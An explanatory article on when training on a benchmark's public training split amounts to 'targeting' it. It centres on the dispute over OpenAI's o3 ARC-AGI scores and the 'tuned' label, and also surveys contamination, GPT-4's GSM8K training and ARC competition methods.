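# When does training on a benchmark's public training split count as targeting it?

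## What a public training split is for

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare different systems. Many benchmarks have two parts. The makers publish one part, the public training split, with its answers so that developers can train on it or study it. They keep the other part, the held-out set, away from developers and use it only for scoring.

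AI companies, benchmark makers and outside critics disagree about how to interpret a model's score when the company has trained it on the benchmark's public training split. Some consider this an ordinary use of data that the makers released for training. Others say the company has targeted one test, so the score no longer shows general ability. Some researchers would rather give every model the same preparation before comparing them, and some care only whether the company discloses what it did.

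### Training data and test data

The split exists because a program that has memorised the answers to a thousand questions will get them all right but may be useless on new ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes the usual remedy, in which practitioners train on one part of the data and measure performance on the other part, hoping it will act as a fresh sample.

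*Language Models* (2023), a guide for newcomers, compares using test data early to a student coming across the final exam weeks early. The student may not know what it is and may behave honourably, but the instructor still can't conclude from a high mark that the student learned the material. The guide's "cardinal rule" is that researchers must not use test data for any purpose before the final test.

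No such rule governs the training split. "Anything goes on the training set," Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on why benchmarks have worked. According to *Fairness and machine learning* (2021), TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech whose first prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had the modern split into training and test sets. The linguist Mark Liberman called this arrangement the common task framework. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) lists its parts: a public training dataset, competitors who enrol to learn a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each rule on test data that the competitors cannot access.

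Under that arrangement, complaining that a competitor had trained on the training split would have made no sense, because entering the competition meant doing so. A model built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, learned from the training pictures to tell a Blenheim Spaniel from a Welsh Springer, and was then tested on new pictures of the same breeds. The score measured only how well a method learned this task from these examples, and all competitors had the same examples to learn from.

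### When developers began to choose their own data

Before large language models, whoever designed an evaluation generally specified both the training set and the test set, according to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Now the model's developer chooses the training data, much of it text from the web, and often keeps it secret, while the evaluation's designer controls only the test. When the data is secret, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the test was in the model's training data, which Zhang and colleagues call train-test overlap, or how much similar material it was trained on. A model that ranks higher may therefore be worse; in the words of Hardt's essay, it "may have simply crammed better for the test."

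AI companies disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The companies averaged 15% on five questions about the properties of their training data, such as its size and the subjects it covers, and eight scored zero. None adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests on which it reported results.

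Benchmark tasks can enter a model's training at any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples of what they want it to do. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge grades the attempts, and training makes answers like the higher-graded ones more likely. Developers often call everything after pretraining "post-training". A web crawl can include a benchmark in the pretraining data without anyone noticing. Including one in post-training more often requires a decision, because somebody has to assemble the examples.

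*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) notes that the post-training mixture for OLMo 2, a language model with published training data, explicitly includes the training split of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its developers kept the test split for evaluation. This is unremarkable by the standards of 1988. But a reader who compares OLMo 2's GSM8K score with that of a competitor that doesn't disclose its training data doesn't know whether the competitor did the same, less, or much more.

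### The ARC puzzles

The dispute centres on ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, now runs it. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills and solves problems "for which it was neither explicitly designed nor trained". The quotation comes from *ARC Prize 2024*, the technical report on that year's competition (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024).

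Each ARC task is a small visual puzzle. The solver typically sees two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce its output, including the correct height and width. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong.

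*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) mentions "objects fall down" as a typical rule from the first version of the benchmark. The example inputs might show coloured shapes floating in mid-grid, and the outputs the same shapes resting on the bottom edge. Most people would see the rule at once and could fill in the last grid without putting it into words. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, combines several rules in one puzzle. One task requires the solver to crop the grid to a framed rectangle, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole that matches its shape.

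ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 each divide their tasks into four sets. The counts for ARC-AGI-1 come from the 2024 technical report, and those for ARC-AGI-2 come from the table on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Learning the format and the basic concepts; training systems |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Developers' own testing |
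| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Scoring commercial models through their APIs |
| Private | 100 | 120 | Official competition scores |

To test a company's model through an API, the interface outsiders use to send it questions, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles through the company's computers, where they could leak. ARC Prize therefore calls this set semi-private. It keeps the private tasks off outside companies' systems.

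An official document, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), lists only 400 public training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, "imported from ARC-AGI-1". ARC Prize's dataset pages list 1,000, as does the *ARC-AGI-2* entry by the research group Epoch AI, which gives a total of 1,360 tasks. The set of 1,000 mixes old tasks with new ones, so the 400 are probably just the old ones.

ARC's training split is meant to expose a system to the task format and to a few ideas that small children already have, such as that objects persist, that they can be counted, and that shapes can be symmetrical or connected. The puzzles presuppose these ideas, but each one follows its own logic and is intended to be impossible to prepare for in advance. The split therefore has a more limited purpose than ImageNet's, which teaches the distinctions that the test measures. Whether ARC's training tasks teach more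 than background is an empirical question, and by 2026 Chollet and colleagues had come to think that models were overfitting to the ARC format, "accidentally or intentionally".

ARC Prize explicitly allows developers to train on the training split. On its page for the first version, it calls that set a "playground to train your system", and in the table for the second, it tells developers to train their systems on it. Its position on the public evaluation set is less clear. In the data repository, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, ARC Prize asks developers not to let information from the evaluation tasks into their algorithm, even by looking at the tasks during development. Yet MindsAI, the team with the highest private-set score of the 2024 competition (55.5%), had pretrained its model on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet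 and colleagues report this without complaint, and the team missed out on a prize only because it kept its code closed. Pretraining on those tasks did no obvious harm, since the score came from other tasks. But "we trained on the public ARC data" can refer to either set, and the organisers explicitly invite developers to train only on the training split.

### A ladder of exposure

"Training on the benchmark" is similarly loose. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, observes that a copied test question, a paraphrase of it, its source document and an online discussion of the benchmark all inflate scores, but by different mechanisms and to different degrees. Training material can be roughly ordered by how close it is to the test, from unrelated material to the test itself.

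1. No exposure. Nothing from the benchmark reaches the model. For a famous benchmark and a model trained on the web, this is hard to achieve and harder to prove.

2. Accidental copying from the web. Zhang and colleagues describe three routes. A crawler may scrape the benchmark from a public repository. The benchmark may draw on material, such as Wikipedia articles, that was already in the training data. Or a company may store the questions that evaluators send to its model and later train on them. Some makers plant a canary string, a unique run of characters, in their files so that developers can filter them out, but copies often circulate without it.

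3. Deliberate inclusion of the training split, as with OLMo 2 and GSM8K.

4. Mass training on lookalike tasks. The 2024 ARC competitors could draw on a collection of 400,000 additional ARC-like puzzles, and on Re-ARC, a program that generates endless new instances of the 400 original training tasks. The winners of the 2025 competition also relied heavily on synthetic data.

5. Paraphrased test items. The developer, or a program that produces training data, rewords the held-out questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, of 13 billion parameters, on reworded test questions. It reached the level of GPT-4, and the usual search for matching strings of words did not catch the overlap.

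6. The test items themselves.

Nobody in this dispute defends training on test items or on paraphrases of them. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) calls training on test items "the cardinal sin of ML evaluation". Accidental copying is low on the ladder because, where the test is hidden, a crawler should find only the public tasks. If it does pick up test items with their answers, the resulting score is as worthless as one from deliberate cheating, as the exam example shows, though the developer deserves less blame.

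The main dispute is over deliberate use of the training split and over lookalike tasks. Neither puts test items into the model, so a search for copied questions would not detect them. Lookalikes are the harder case because their number has no natural limit. Everyone has the same thousand published puzzles, but a rich company can generate millions more. *Benchmark Contamination* calls this "distributional" contamination, in which "the item is new, but the template is not", and the model can bypass the reasoning that the test was supposed to require. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) also counts synthetic problems of a similar type as contamination, in the same series as exact copies. This is much broader than the word's usual meaning, which is test items or close copies in the training data. ARC Prize's 2024 report, by contrast, treats lookalike puzzles as a normal part of a good entry,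 and the organisation awarded its prizes accordingly.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what benchmarks are meant to measure. If GSM8K is meant to test whether a model can do school mathematics, practising school mathematics is a fair way to get better at it. ARC was designed to measure how a system handles tasks it has not practised, so the same kind of practice may make its scores a less accurate measure of that ability.

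### What people mean by "targeting"

Targeting a benchmark loosely means preparing a model to score higher on it. ARC Prize uses the word in at least three ways in its own documents, and only one describes an offence.

Targeting a benchmark often just means taking it as a research goal. The 2024 report calls ARC-AGI "the target of three public competitions", and the 2025 report says that its competition "targeted" ARC-AGI-2. The organisers wanted this, and in 2024 they offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private set.

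"Targeting" can also refer to training on the benchmark's materials, either its public tasks or imitations of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's third version, uses the word in this sense when it gives "targeted optimization" as a reason for changing the public set from a training resource to a demonstration. It treats such optimisation as a risk for the designer to reduce and does not accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

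ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* lets anyone use the public tasks for research and development, but it doesn't allow targeting the hidden tasks. It lists "targeting our evaluation sets" as an example of a violation, along with manipulating results. ARC Prize says it will investigate any submission it has reason to suspect, and may remove the scores and bar the party from future tests, permanently if necessary.

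A company can easily answer an accusation in one of these senses as if it had been made in another. Zhang and colleagues mention claims that OpenAI cheated on ARC-AGI with its o3 model, which OpenAI denied. A company in that position can truthfully deny having used the hidden tasks even if it trained on the public ones, but that denial would not answer a critic who meant the public ones.

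## The "tuned" label on OpenAI's o3 chart

OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. The model succeeded o1, the company's first "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained both models with reinforcement learning and used more of it for o3. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, joined Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mark Chen, its head of research, on the livestream to present o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published the same day.

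| Task set | Tasks | Score with 6 samples per task | Score with 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 100 | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 82.8% | 91.5% |

A sample is one complete run at a puzzle. Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), thinks o3 returns the answer that comes up most often across its samples. OpenAI chose the two levels of computing power. On the semi-private tasks, o3 wrote about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per sample at both levels, so the extra computing power in the larger run went into more samples, not longer ones. ARC Prize has since revised its cost estimates to $26 per semi-private task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger. Only the smaller run was under the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit on total cost, and it took first place there.

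Both scores were far above those of any general-purpose model a few months earlier. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and GPT-4o 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). By September 2026, ARC Prize had measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on the benchmark's third version, ARC-AGI-3, when the model ran with a particularly powerful setup, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

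### The word and the note

The word "tuned" came from ARC Prize, although people often speak of OpenAI's chart. ARC Prize marked both o3 results "tuned" on a chart in its written report. OpenAI showed a different chart during the livestream, and at least one viewer noticed that the word wasn't on it.

ARC Prize explained the "tuned" label in a note under the results. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that it trained the tested o3 on "75% of the Public Training set", or 300 tasks, and had given no more detail. ARC Prize said it had "not yet tested the ARC-untrained model" and so didn't know how much of the performance came from the ARC data.

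ARC Prize disclosed the training in the first sentence of its report, which describes o3 as "trained on the ARC-AGI-1 Public Training set". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied that sentence onto his blog the same day, so ARC Prize can't have added it later in response to complaints. Nobody on stage mentioned the training during the livestream.

As the note spread, some readers misattributed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* (2024), a long digest of the first reactions, quotes it as a statement by OpenAI. ARC Prize wrote the note, summarizing what OpenAI had told it, and could not check the figure.

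### What OpenAI's staff said

The claim that OpenAI "targeted" ARC and the claim that it didn't both come from the livestream. Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing* is a machine transcript of the broadcast that doesn't name the speakers. After Kamradt presented the scores, someone from OpenAI called ARC "a benchmark that we've been targeting" and said that it had been on their minds for a very long time. The speaker then started to qualify this with "worth mentioning that we didn't", but broke off, said "we target", and praised the benchmark. The speaker began another sentence about not having done something specific, and broke off again after a few words about "the general".

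A tidied version of the remark soon circulated, in which the speaker says that OpenAI did no specific work on ARC and that the score came from its general effort. The speaker probably meant that, but those words are not in the transcript. Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, attributes the remark to Altman and reports it as a statement that OpenAI hadn't "targeted" the test. In the transcript, however, the speaker affirms the targeting and seems to deny only that OpenAI made special preparations.

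The two remarks are consistent if "targeting" means having ARC as a research goal. The audience could not tell from them that o3 had been trained on ARC puzzles. Kamradt had just described ARC as a test of learning new skills on the fly, so a listener could easily conclude that o3 had never seen such a puzzle.

Rythm Garg, who worked on o3 at OpenAI, gave a more precise account in writing, which Mowshowitz quotes. Garg wrote that OpenAI used one "fully general" model for all its o3 evaluations, and that its training data included part of the ARC training set, but as "a tiny fraction of the broader o3 train distribution". Garg added that OpenAI had not fine-tuned the final checkpoint (the model as saved at the end of training) further for any particular domain. Emmett Shear, a technology executive, then asked whether anyone on the team had thought of ARC-like problems as something to improve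 at while designing and training o3. Garg said no, and described ARC as one of many evaluations that people at OpenAI found useful for monitoring progress.

Garg's answer is hard to take literally. OpenAI knew that it had used 75% of a particular set, and such a round share suggests that someone chose it, although 300 puzzles could also have entered the data from the web. A researcher may have held back the remaining quarter to check progress during training. So someone at OpenAI probably gave ARC at least some thought when dividing the set. Garg may still have been right about Shear's real question, which was whether the team had designed o3 around this kind of problem.

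Another employee, Brandon McKinzie, said that the prompt was just a format that had looked clean, which rules out elaborate instructions as the cause of the score. Nat McAleese, also an employee, gave ARC as an example of a test "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated", and cited the scores on both the semi-private and the public tasks. But the public tasks can't be guaranteed uncontaminated, because anyone could download them.

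### What "tuned" could mean

Informed readers had different ideas of what OpenAI had done. Mitchell wrote that the company had fine-tuned o3 on 300 of the 400 training tasks. Marcus called it pretraining on what he believed to be hundreds of public examples. Others assumed reinforcement learning. These are different stages of training, and ARC Prize didn't say in its note which OpenAI had used.

Garg's statement flatly denies that OpenAI made a special copy of o3 for ARC, and nothing published at the time contradicts it. "Tuned" usually suggests fine-tuning, and a special copy would be the most damaging form of it. OpenAI would have trained a copy of the finished o3 on ARC puzzles and given ARC Prize only that copy. The ARC score would then belong to a model no customer would use, and OpenAI could not fairly have presented it beside o3's programming and mathematics results as though one system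 had achieved them all.

Suppose instead that OpenAI trained one general model, with the 300 puzzles as a small part of its data, and ran that same model on every test. Its 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2%, can't have come from practice with coloured grids. In that case, the ARC puzzles mostly taught o3 what an ARC task looks like and how to write out an answer, and its ARC score is fairly good evidence of general ability. But the score still doesn't show whether o3 could do as well without the ARC training, a question Mitchell raises in a footnote.

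Training on only 300 puzzles is less reassuring if the training uses reinforcement learning. A program can check the answer to any ARC puzzle, so a developer can give the model a lot of practice by having it repeat the same few hundred. The model would then learn methods for solving ARC-like problems as well as the format. A high score on new puzzles would show that it could apply those methods to rules it hadn't seen, which is a real ability but a narrower one than working out an unfamiliar kind of problem from nothing.

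Garg's statement is compatible with this, because OpenAI could have trained a general model with ARC puzzles among its reinforcement learning tasks and done no extra fine-tuning at the end. The phrase "tiny fraction" doesn't settle the matter, because Garg didn't say whether it was a fraction of the tasks, the text or the computing power. The best guess is probably that OpenAI did include the puzzles in reinforcement learning, since it relied heavily on that method for o3 and ARC suits it well.

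OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained o3 on synthetic ARC tasks. Chollet said that, as far as he could tell, the company hadn't generated any, and Mitchell had the same impression but wasn't certain. If they were right, o3 had less ARC-specific preparation than many entries in that year's competition.

The label also made OpenAI's o1 models look unprepared by comparison, because they were on the same chart with no note about their training. ARC Prize hadn't established that they were unprepared. When it tested o1-preview in September, it used the same prompt as for GPT-4o and tried to measure the model "without layering on any optimization", but that describes the test and not the model's earlier training. In its report, ARC Prize didn't say whether o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had trained on ARC tasks. Those tasks had been online since 2019, so some exposure was likely. o3 may well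 have trained more on ARC tasks than the others, but the chart can't show how much more.

### The charge that o3 cheated

The bluntest accusation appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, in a post titled *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*. The poster argued that ARC is a good test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work, because the rules of its problems are in nobody's training data. In the poster's view, training o3 on the public tasks turned ARC into one more test of rules learned from training data. The poster thought most of o3's performance probably came from the ARC data, and asked why OpenAI hadn't published the score of an o3 not trained on ARC if it could do as well.

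Commenters replied that the benchmark's makers had published the training set for this purpose, and that OpenAI hadn't used all of it. One argued that a few hundred examples would mainly teach the model to format its answers correctly and get used to visual puzzles, and that people also need some practice before they are good at most valuable tasks. Another pointed out that the previous top system had trained only on ARC material, and had kept training during the test itself, without drawing complaints. This commenter asked why anyone should object to a smaller amount of ARC training in a large general model. Another reply argued that almost every advance in machine learning involves some change of data or setup, so a rule that required a caveat on o3's result would require one on nearly every other result.

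The first version of the post accused OpenAI outright of cheating. The poster later apologised, put "cheated" in quotation marks and conceded that the rules allowed the training, though the title stayed the same.

The poster's remaining argument, about comparison, is much better than the title. The poster wrote that people use ARC in two ways. A competition team fits a system to the training set and then tries to solve hidden tasks, while someone comparing general-purpose models wants to know how well each one does on ARC without preparation. The specialised competition entries scored higher than o1, but nobody concluded that they were more intelligent, because everyone understood that they had been prepared for ARC and o1 hadn't. Readers didn't make the same allowance for o3. They compared it with models like o1, although it had been prepared like the competition entries.

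The argument assumes that the other general models had done no reinforcement learning on ARC-like questions, which the poster couldn't support because nobody outside the companies knew. The inference from OpenAI's silence is weaker still. If ARC puzzles were part of o3's general training, there may have been no version of o3 trained without them to test, and OpenAI would have had to repeat an expensive training run to make one. ARC Prize's phrase "the ARC-untrained model" suggests that the organization thought such a model existed or soon would, but its report doesn't explain why.

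Marcus accepted that OpenAI had kept to the test's rules, but he wrote that an average viewer might have thought o3 took the test as a person would, with only a few sample items. He also objected that both charts made the jump from o1 to o3 look bigger than it was by leaving out strong results from other groups, including an MIT laboratory that scored about halfway between the two models. He thought the most useful missing number was o3's score without the ARC training, and he reports that Chollet publicly agreed.

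Mowshowitz defended the training. He argued that the ARC tasks are good data and that a developer would sensibly include them even with no plan to take the test. If anything, he thought o3 deserved credit for needing only 300 examples and a simple instruction. He thought the real objection was that OpenAI had made the result look more impressive than it was. That is very close to Marcus's position, although Mowshowitz was far more impressed by the model. By the end of December, few people were still claiming that OpenAI had broken a rule. The disagreement was over whether OpenAI should have disclosed the training during the broadcast and how much of the score the training explained.

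### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and told ARC Prize that it was not the model from December. At first, the released model seemed to be an o3 without the ARC training. ARC Prize began calling the December model o3-preview and tested the new one for *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

The released o3 scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, which was new and much harder, it scored 1.9% and 2.9%. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. That is close to the December scores, but the model tended to finish the easier tasks first, and ARC Prize warned against using the number.

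The difference between 53 and 75.7 does not isolate the effect of the training split, because OpenAI had also changed almost everything else.

| | o3-preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private score | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% |
| Model | Text only | A different model that also takes images |
| Computing power during the test | More than any setting of the released model | Low and medium settings |
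| ARC training data | 75%, by OpenAI's account | No direct training; indirect exposure likely |
| Product tuning | None reported | Fine-tuned for chat and other products |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the model for cost and real-world use. Any of these changes could lower its ARC score. A smaller model may reason less well, and o3-preview had gained about 12 points just from taking more samples. Fine-tuning a model to be a pleasant, quick assistant may also make it worse at long puzzles.

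Results on FrontierMath support this explanation. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch AI, which makes that benchmark, tested the released o3 and got a score of about 10%, while OpenAI had announced over 25% in December. The comparison is imperfect, since Epoch used an updated version of the benchmark and OpenAI had used more computing power. But the score fell by more than half on a test unrelated to ARC's coloured grids, so the ARC score would probably have dropped a long way even if OpenAI had left the ARC tasks in the training data.

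The released model's score makes it less likely that o3-preview owed nearly all its success to the 300 puzzles. If it had, the released model, which was smaller and had no direct ARC training, should have fallen back towards o1-preview's 18%. It scored 53% at its medium setting, and might have done slightly better if it hadn't failed to return seven of the hundred answers, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. So a general model could solve about half of these puzzles without deliberate practice on them. O3-preview's smaller run scored 23 points higher than the medium setting. If the other changes all made the released model worse at ARC, the training split contributed at most those 23 points. That is a big assumption, because OpenAI had four more months to improve its methods, and some of what it learned may have raised the released model's score.

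A developer can't simply remove 300 examples from a model that has already learned from them, so the released o3 must have come from a separate training run or from a checkpoint saved before the ARC tasks were added. After the April account, critics questioned the December one. They asked why OpenAI would leave the tasks out the second time if they had been such a minor part of the training data, and some concluded that the company had tailored o3-preview to ARC after all. A separate run for a smaller product model, with a different mixture of data, would explain the facts just as well. ARC Prize did not report any reason from OpenAI for the change.

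To measure the effect properly, someone would have to train the same model with and without the 300 puzzles and test both versions with the same number of samples. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reported such an experiment in December or April.

### Seventy-five per cent of what?

ARC Prize also changed its description of o3-preview's training data, from "75% of the Public Training set" in December to "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset" in April. Taken literally, the second phrase describes a different and more serious case, though it sounds like a looser version of the first.

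ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks, so 75% of it is 750. The public training split has only 400, so at least 350 would have had to come from somewhere else, most obviously the public evaluation set. If "dataset" means only the 800 public tasks, 75% is 600, and at least 200 of those must be evaluation tasks. In either case, o3-preview would have trained on at least half of the public evaluation tasks on which it later scored 82.8% and 91.5%, which would make those scores nearly useless as evidence that it could solve new puzzles.

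Even then, the semi-private scores could still be valid, because the 800 public tasks are enough to supply all 750 without any hidden ones. But o3-preview would have trained on at least twice as many ARC tasks as the December note implied, many of them evaluation tasks, which Mitchell describes as somewhat harder than the training tasks. OpenAI would also have gone beyond what ARC Prize explicitly invites developers to do.

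The December wording is almost certainly correct. ARC Prize wrote it to explain the word "tuned" and named the exact set, while the April phrase comes from a short list of differences between two models. Garg, who had no need to copy ARC Prize's terms, also referred to a subset of the "public training set". o3 scored higher on the public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones, but so had other models, so the gap doesn't suggest anything more unusual.

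The looser wording still spread, and The Decoder repeated it in April. *Thoughts on OpenAI o3* (eregis, 2024) had already said in December that OpenAI trained o3 on 75% of the problems in "the public dataset", which would mean 600 tasks instead of 300. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by publishing a list of the tasks it used.

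## The view that the training split is there to be used

The simplest defence of how OpenAI trained o3 is that ARC Prize published a set of tasks for training and OpenAI trained on most of them. The rules allowed it, and the semi-private tasks then tested the model on puzzles it hadn't seen. People who hold this view see nothing wrong with using the training split, and think that leaving it out only makes a model less prepared for the test.

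The main support for this view comes from ARC Prize's own instructions. In its data repository, ARC Prize says that the training tasks "can be used for training AI models" and suggests using them to teach an algorithm "ARC-relevant cognitive priors", the ideas that people learn in childhood and need to solve the puzzles. A program has no childhood experience to learn these ideas from, so it needs another source, and Chollet and colleagues designed the training tasks to cover all of them.

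ARC Prize's testing policy lets anyone use the public tasks and sets no limit on what outside entrants spend on training a model in advance. For commercial models, it relies partly on the market to discourage narrow preparation. It requires a company's API to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that paying customers push the company towards models that are good at many things. This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI would sell a model that could do little besides ARC, but not that a company would add a few hundred puzzles to a general model's training data, since the model would be no less useful to its customers.

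The unseen tasks are supposed to expose a model that has merely memorised the training split, and the gap in scores can be large. Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* that their small model solved 96.1% of the training tasks and 21.7% of the evaluation tasks. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the training tasks are also simpler, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. But on this view the training did no harm, because nobody would take 96.1% as the model's ARC score.

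### GPT-4 and the mathematics problems

OpenAI had trained a flagship model on benchmark training data before, and had said so in print. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, as 92.0%, against 57.1% for GPT-3.5. An asterisk marks the 92.0% in the results table, and OpenAI explains in the caption that it "included part of the training set in the GPT-4 pre-training mix".

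In the appendix, OpenAI says it mixed in data from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, another mathematics benchmark, to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. It held back some of that data, so GPT-4 may or may not have seen a given training problem. The material was "a tiny fraction" of the training budget, the phrase Rythm Garg later used about o3's ARC puzzles. OpenAI recommends reading the GSM8K score as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning". True few-shot transfer means that a model gets a few worked examples in its prompt and has had no special training for the benchmark.

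The warning mattered because the table had no column for such a score. OpenAI listed GPT-4 under "evaluated few-shot". The best outside model tested that way had scored 58.8% on GSM8K, and the best outside system of any kind, including those tuned for the benchmark, had scored 87.3%. GPT-4 beat both, but a reader who compared it only with the 58.8% would have overestimated its lead.

OpenAI was stricter about test material. It left BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, out of GPT-4's reported results after discovering that parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. It also searched the pretraining data for GSM8K's test questions and estimated the overlap at about 1%. So in 2023 OpenAI followed the fair-use view by reporting a score after deliberate training on a training split, with a mark beside it, and withholding one after accidental exposure to a test.

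The GPT-4 precedent is only weak support for training o3 on ARC puzzles. OpenAI added the mathematics problems to make GPT-4 better at mathematics, which many users want for its own sake. Few people want coloured grids completed, so training on ARC puzzles is useful to most users only if it improves the model's reasoning elsewhere. Testing the model on a hidden set of further ARC puzzles can't show that it does.

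### What competition entrants do

Entrants in the ARC competitions train on the same public tasks as OpenAI did, and usually on far more, so o3's 300 puzzles would have been light preparation by their standards. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC, the 2025 winner, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private set with a system that relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Keya Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on ARC data and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1.

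NVARC and Hu's team also used test-time training, in which a program keeps learning during the test. Every ARC puzzle comes with a few solved examples. The program makes many variants of them by rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids, then trains briefly on those before attempting the unsolved grid. In its guide, ARC Prize recommends the method to newcomers and reports that a leading language model fine-tuned on millions of synthetic puzzles scored only about 10%, while an entry by Jack Cole that also trained on each test puzzle's examples reached 34%. ARC Prize (2024) called test-time training a standout approach of that year's contest and credited researchers from MIT and Cornell with 47.5% on the semi-private set.

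Jack Cole and Mohammad Osman (2025) give a principled reason for allowing training on the public split in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. They argue that deep learning consists of a network and an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's connections as it learns, and that the two together can form the new abstractions an unfamiliar puzzle requires. In their view, freezing the network before the test removes the part of the system that learns, even though the benchmark is meant to measure learning.

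Time limits make training on the public tasks nearly necessary in practice. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, Ronan McGovern (2025) worked with a very small network that is usually trained for about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each. The competition's time limit allows roughly 15,000 steps of 384 examples, a hundredth of the usual training. McGovern therefore trained the network on public ARC tasks before the competition, when no time limit applied, and used the competition hours to adapt it to the new puzzles.

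Yet training on public puzzles may do little by itself for a small model. N8python reports in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* that a network with 50 million parameters solved 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks without test-time training and 47.75% with it. The higher figure also benefited from 128 candidate answers per puzzle and a second guess, so test-time training doesn't account for the whole increase.

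### Training on the evaluation puzzles

Some small solvers take this further and train on the examples from all the evaluation puzzles at once, with the answers hidden. People who otherwise accept test-time training disagree about these solvers.

The best-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set with a network of only 27 million parameters. Sapient trained it on the solved examples from 960 puzzles, of which 400 came from the public training split, 160 from the related benchmark ConceptARC, and 400 from the same evaluation set it was scored on. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* concludes that this "does not imply any data leakage", because the model never saw the test pairs, which are the part of each evaluation puzzle that is scored.

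ARC Prize also ran HRM on the semi-private set, where it scored 32%. A model overfitted to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less. ARC Prize then retrained HRM on the evaluation puzzles alone, without the official training split or ConceptARC, and its public score fell only from 41% to 31%. The official training split, which is what people argue about in o3's case, therefore contributed at most ten points to HRM's score.

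A hobbyist's solver drew more anger. mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learns from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It trains on the training and evaluation puzzles together, which critics called training on the test. mvakde replied that the phrase means training on the test's answers, which the program never saw. If a puzzle has three solved pairs and a fourth grid to complete, any solver may study the three pairs.

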